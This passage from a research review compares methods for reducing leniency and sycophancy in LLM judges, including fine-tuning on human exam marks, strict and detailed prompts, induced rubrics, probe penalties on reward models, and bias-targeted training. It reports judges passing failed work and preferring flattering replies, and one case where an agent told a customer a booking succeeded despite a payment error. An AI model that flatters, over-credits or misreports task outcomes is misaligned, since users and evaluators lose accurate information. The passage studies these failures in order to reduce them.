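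The judge in this experiment was lenient towards flattery because its instructions told it to be, so making it stricter would require only a different rubric. The student's sycophancy, however, remains in its weights after the rubric is gone. If a developer used that student as the next judge, with a neutral rubric, any extra leniency would have to come from what it had learned as a conversational assistant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't test this, but their 40 trained models could be used to do so. Because the average gap in sycophancy was only 3 points, the test would need either a very large set of faulty work or longer training to produce a more sycophantic judge.

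## How far does working on the judge directly reduce leniency?

Working on the judge directly can reduce leniency a great deal. Fine-tuning on human marks of real work gave the best results, making five small models at least as reliable as a human grader. Prompts that demand strictness are much less dependable, because they mostly move the judge's threshold and can make it fail nearly everyone. Any benefit from anti-sycophancy training should be compared with these results.

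### Training on human marks

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026), models marked two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students) and one in machine learning (1,038 students). Two people had independently marked each student's work. The researchers fine-tuned five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, to give the average of the two human marks. They trained the models on about 3,900 marked answers from both exams and tested them on other students' work. The table shows how far the models' marks were from the human average.

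| Exam | Average error before training | Trained on the other exam only | Trained on both exams | Average gap between the two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (35 points) | 5.54 | 3.57 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| Machine learning (about 65 points) | 7.95 | 5.36 | 3.41 | 5.19 |

Comparing the models' error with the gap between graders makes the models look better than they should, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer test compared each model with the individual graders. In nine of the ten combinations of model and exam, the models trained on both exams still disagreed with the graders less than the graders disagreed with each other. In the tenth, there was no clear difference.

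The training did more than make the models stricter. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 19.8 points on the computer vision exam, where people averaged 25.3, but 40.5 on the machine learning exam, where people averaged 30.9. Because it was too harsh on one and too generous on the other, no single change of threshold could have corrected both. It also barely distinguished between the computer vision students. Giving every student the average mark would have produced an error of roughly six points on that exam, while the trained Llama's error was 2.0, so it had become much better at telling good work from bad.

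Training on one exam's marks also improved marking on the other, but only 54–59% as much as training on the other exam's own marks did. Both exams were in computer science at the same university, so training on conversations that contain no grading would probably improve grading less than that.

### Prompts that demand strictness

Habibullah and colleagues also tested a three-sentence "strict" instruction on 17 open models without fine-tuning. It told the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant who should award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and "never give partial credit" if the code did not run correctly.

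On the computer vision exam, 14 of the 17 models ended up with an average error of at least 8 points out of 35. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave an average mark of 0.00. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave an average mark of 5.75, about 20 points below the human average. Commercial models were less affected. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17.

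The harsh tone had little to do with this. When the researchers tried the sentences separately on three of the models, the "harsh teaching assistant" sentence changed the average error by less than two points, but the ban on partial credit made two of the three stop giving marks. The ban also contradicted the rubric, which required partial credit. In two sets of results that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zero marks came with a written explanation that listed partial credit.

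On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 models more accurate. With a neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked too generously, and the instruction tended to help the most generous models most (a correlation of −0.73 between a model's original bias and the change in its error). A threshold shift would produce this pattern, because lower marks make a generous grader more accurate and a fair one less accurate. Anti-sycophancy training that only lowered a judge's marks could therefore appear to work on one exam but reduce accuracy on another.

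Fine-tuning on human marks nearly removed this sensitivity. The average error of the models trained on both exams rose by at most 0.32 points under the strict instruction or either of two other harsh ones.

### More detailed prompts

A less drastic way to make a judge stricter is to give it a more detailed prompt. The 60 judge designs in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction, while the longest added principles for classifying answers, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

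The leniency figure mentioned earlier, which fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, is the share of all errors that were wrongful passes, so it could also have fallen because the models failed more correct answers. The next table uses the paper's error counts to separate the two kinds of error. Each model gave about 1,200 verdicts with each prompt.

| Judge | Wrongful passes, shortest prompt | Wrongful passes, longest prompt | Wrongful fails, shortest prompt | Wrongful fails, longest prompt |
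|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 16 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 | 22 | 4 | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 | 9 | 56 |
| All ten models | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

Across all ten models, the longest prompt cut wrongful passes by a quarter and tripled wrongful fails. Most of this looks like a shift in the threshold for passing an answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra didn't pass fewer wrong answers, and their leniency rates fell below 30% only because they failed many more correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash did improve, with 13 fewer wrongful passes and no increase in wrongful fails.

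The table may make the longer prompt look worse than it is. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed on an answer, the researchers treated their verdict as correct, so a strict judge that rightly disagreed with a lenient majority would have been counted as wrong. The researchers graded the other 47 answers by hand, and these accounted for 297 of the 330 wrongful passes with the shortest prompt. On these answers, the longest prompt produced 68 fewer wrongful passes and only 25 more wrongful fails than the shortest. Detailed instructions may therefore improve a judge's decisions on the borderline cases where most of the leniency occurs.

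Reasoning effort made almost no difference, with leniency rates of 69.2% at the default setting and 66.9% at the low one. Leniency could still be a failure to find errors, because these judges had an answer key and so had little to work out.

### Rubrics learned from known outcomes

A developer can have a model revise the judge's rubric until its verdicts match known outcomes, rather than writing better instructions by hand. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B as a judge of agents. The model used a generic rubric to judge runs with known outcomes, then looked at the runs it had judged wrongly and rewrote the rubric. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the outcomes of a separate set of runs, and they did not change the judge's weights.

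They tested the final rubric on 62 customer-service tasks, 10 of which the agents had completed and 52 of which they had failed. The judge wrongly passed six of the failures with the new rubric and nine with the generic one. That is a cut of one third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many, and a difference of three runs could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.25). On online shopping tasks, wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

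With either rubric, the judge also rejected eight of the ten successful customer-service runs. Its true positive rate (TPR) stayed at 20%, while its true negative rate (TNR) rose from 83% to 88%. TPR + TNR − 1, which is zero for a judge that guesses, rose from 0.03 to 0.08. The judge improved by accepting fewer failed runs without rejecting more successful ones, but it was still barely better than guessing.

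A written rubric makes it possible to check why the judge rejected something. In one of the three newly caught failures, the booking tool reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The first criterion that Quinn and colleagues list for this rejection is successful authentication, which wasn't the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses a stricter rule, counting a catch only when the judge objects for the right reason, so this one might not count.

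Adding four example runs with known outcomes to the generic rubric made the judge more lenient. Its wrongful passes rose from 9 to 17, so extra detail in a prompt doesn't always make a judge stricter.

### Penalising sycophancy in a reward model

Some researchers have targeted sycophancy in the judge itself. The earliest example here is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024), which altered reward models, the judges whose scores guide preference training. The idea was that correcting the judge should also correct the assistant.

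The method uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The researchers trained it on about 400 replies labelled as sycophantic or not, then subtracted its score from the reward:

new reward = *R* − λ × *S*

*R* is the original reward for a reply, *S* is the probe's sycophancy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply has a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 1.5, while a franker reply has a reward of 1.6 and a score of −0.5. If λ is 0.5, the new rewards are 1.25 and 1.85, so the franker reply now has the higher reward.

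A probe trained only on questions of opinion treated all agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the Earth is round. The researchers therefore added factual questions and labelled a reply to these as sycophantic only if it agreed with a user who was wrong. Buchan's steering direction, which made a model reject true statements, had the same weakness as the opinion-only probe.

To test the method, an assistant wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the reward model chose the best one. With the original reward, choosing from more comments widened the gap in positivity between feedback on poems the user liked and poems the user disliked. With the penalty, choosing from more comments narrowed the gap. With a second reward model, choosing from more comments narrowed the gap even under the original reward, and the penalty narrowed it further.

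The penalty changed which comments the reward model chose, but the experiment didn't include retraining the assistant or testing whether the altered reward model was better at recognising good work. As with other tests of this gap, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean less generous feedback.

### Training a judge not to prefer flattery

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, trained judges against sycophancy and 11 other biases, including a preference for long or confident answers. They define sycophancy in a judge as preferring replies that agree with or flatter the user, whether or not those replies are correct. For example, if a user says that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, a sycophantic judge prefers a reply that agrees over one that corrects the mistake. The judge is assessing replies to someone else, so it isn't pleasing its own user.

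The JudgeBiasBench benchmark starts with pairs of replies that people have already compared. For the sycophancy test, a model rewrote the worse reply to make it more flattering and the better one to make it less so. The bias score is the share of a judge's correct choices that become wrong after the rewriting. On 295 pairs, it was 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 27.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.3% for Auto-J-13B, a model fine-tuned for judging. The four fine-tuned judges scored between 30.0% and 50.3%, so training a model to judge doesn't necessarily make it less sycophantic.

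To reduce the biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional bad replies that combined subtle errors with flattery, false authority or another tempting feature. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to choose between two replies and explain its choice, with a reward for choosing correctly. They trained another version to score each reply. The table averages each judge's results over the biases that apply to it.

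| Judge and training | Correct choices that became wrong | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains its choice, before training | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Explains its choice, ordinary training | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Explains its choice, training with biased replies | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Gives scores, ordinary training | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
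| Gives scores, training with biased replies | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Training on the biased replies greatly reduced the effect of the tempting features and hardly changed accuracy on the original pairs. But both judges trained on them were more accurate with a tempting feature than without one, which suggests that they over-corrected. In most of the tests, the feature was on the worse reply, as it was in the extra training examples, so the judges could have learned that flattery is a sign of a bad answer.

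A rough calculation supports this. The judge that explains its choices corrected about 47% of its original mistakes once the pairs had been altered, compared with 26% for the same judge after ordinary training. Like a threshold shift, the method makes a judge readier to reject any reply with the feature, so the judge might mark down a reply that rightly agrees with the user. Zhou and colleagues didn't test good replies that contained the feature. Chua and colleagues used randomly chosen suggestions in their consistency training to try to avoid this problem.

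Training with the biased replies improved Qwen's general judging less than ordinary training did. On JudgeBench, a separate test of judging, ordinary training raised its agreement with the correct verdicts from 37.1% to 53.4%, while training with the biased replies raised it to only 49.7%. Increasing the biased replies from a fifth of the training pairs to half didn't improve resistance to bias, and it lowered agreement on another test, RMB, from 60.7% to 53.2%.

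These results can't show whether the judges became less lenient, because the tests only compared pairs of replies. Zhou and colleagues report only averages over all the biases after training, so the change in sycophancy alone is unknown. They also didn't test the trained judges in conversation, so we can't tell whether training transfers in the opposite direction, from judging to chatting.

Researchers could run such a test on the version of Qwen that explains its choices by asking it factual questions, objecting to its correct answers and seeing whether it gives way less often than the version with ordinary training. A reduction would still be hard to interpret, because the training examples included flattering replies and the model might have learned about flattery rather than about judging. The exam graders trained by Habibullah and colleagues became much better at grading without training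 on any examples of flattery or pushback. If they also gave way less often in conversation, that would be better evidence that the two behaviours are connected.
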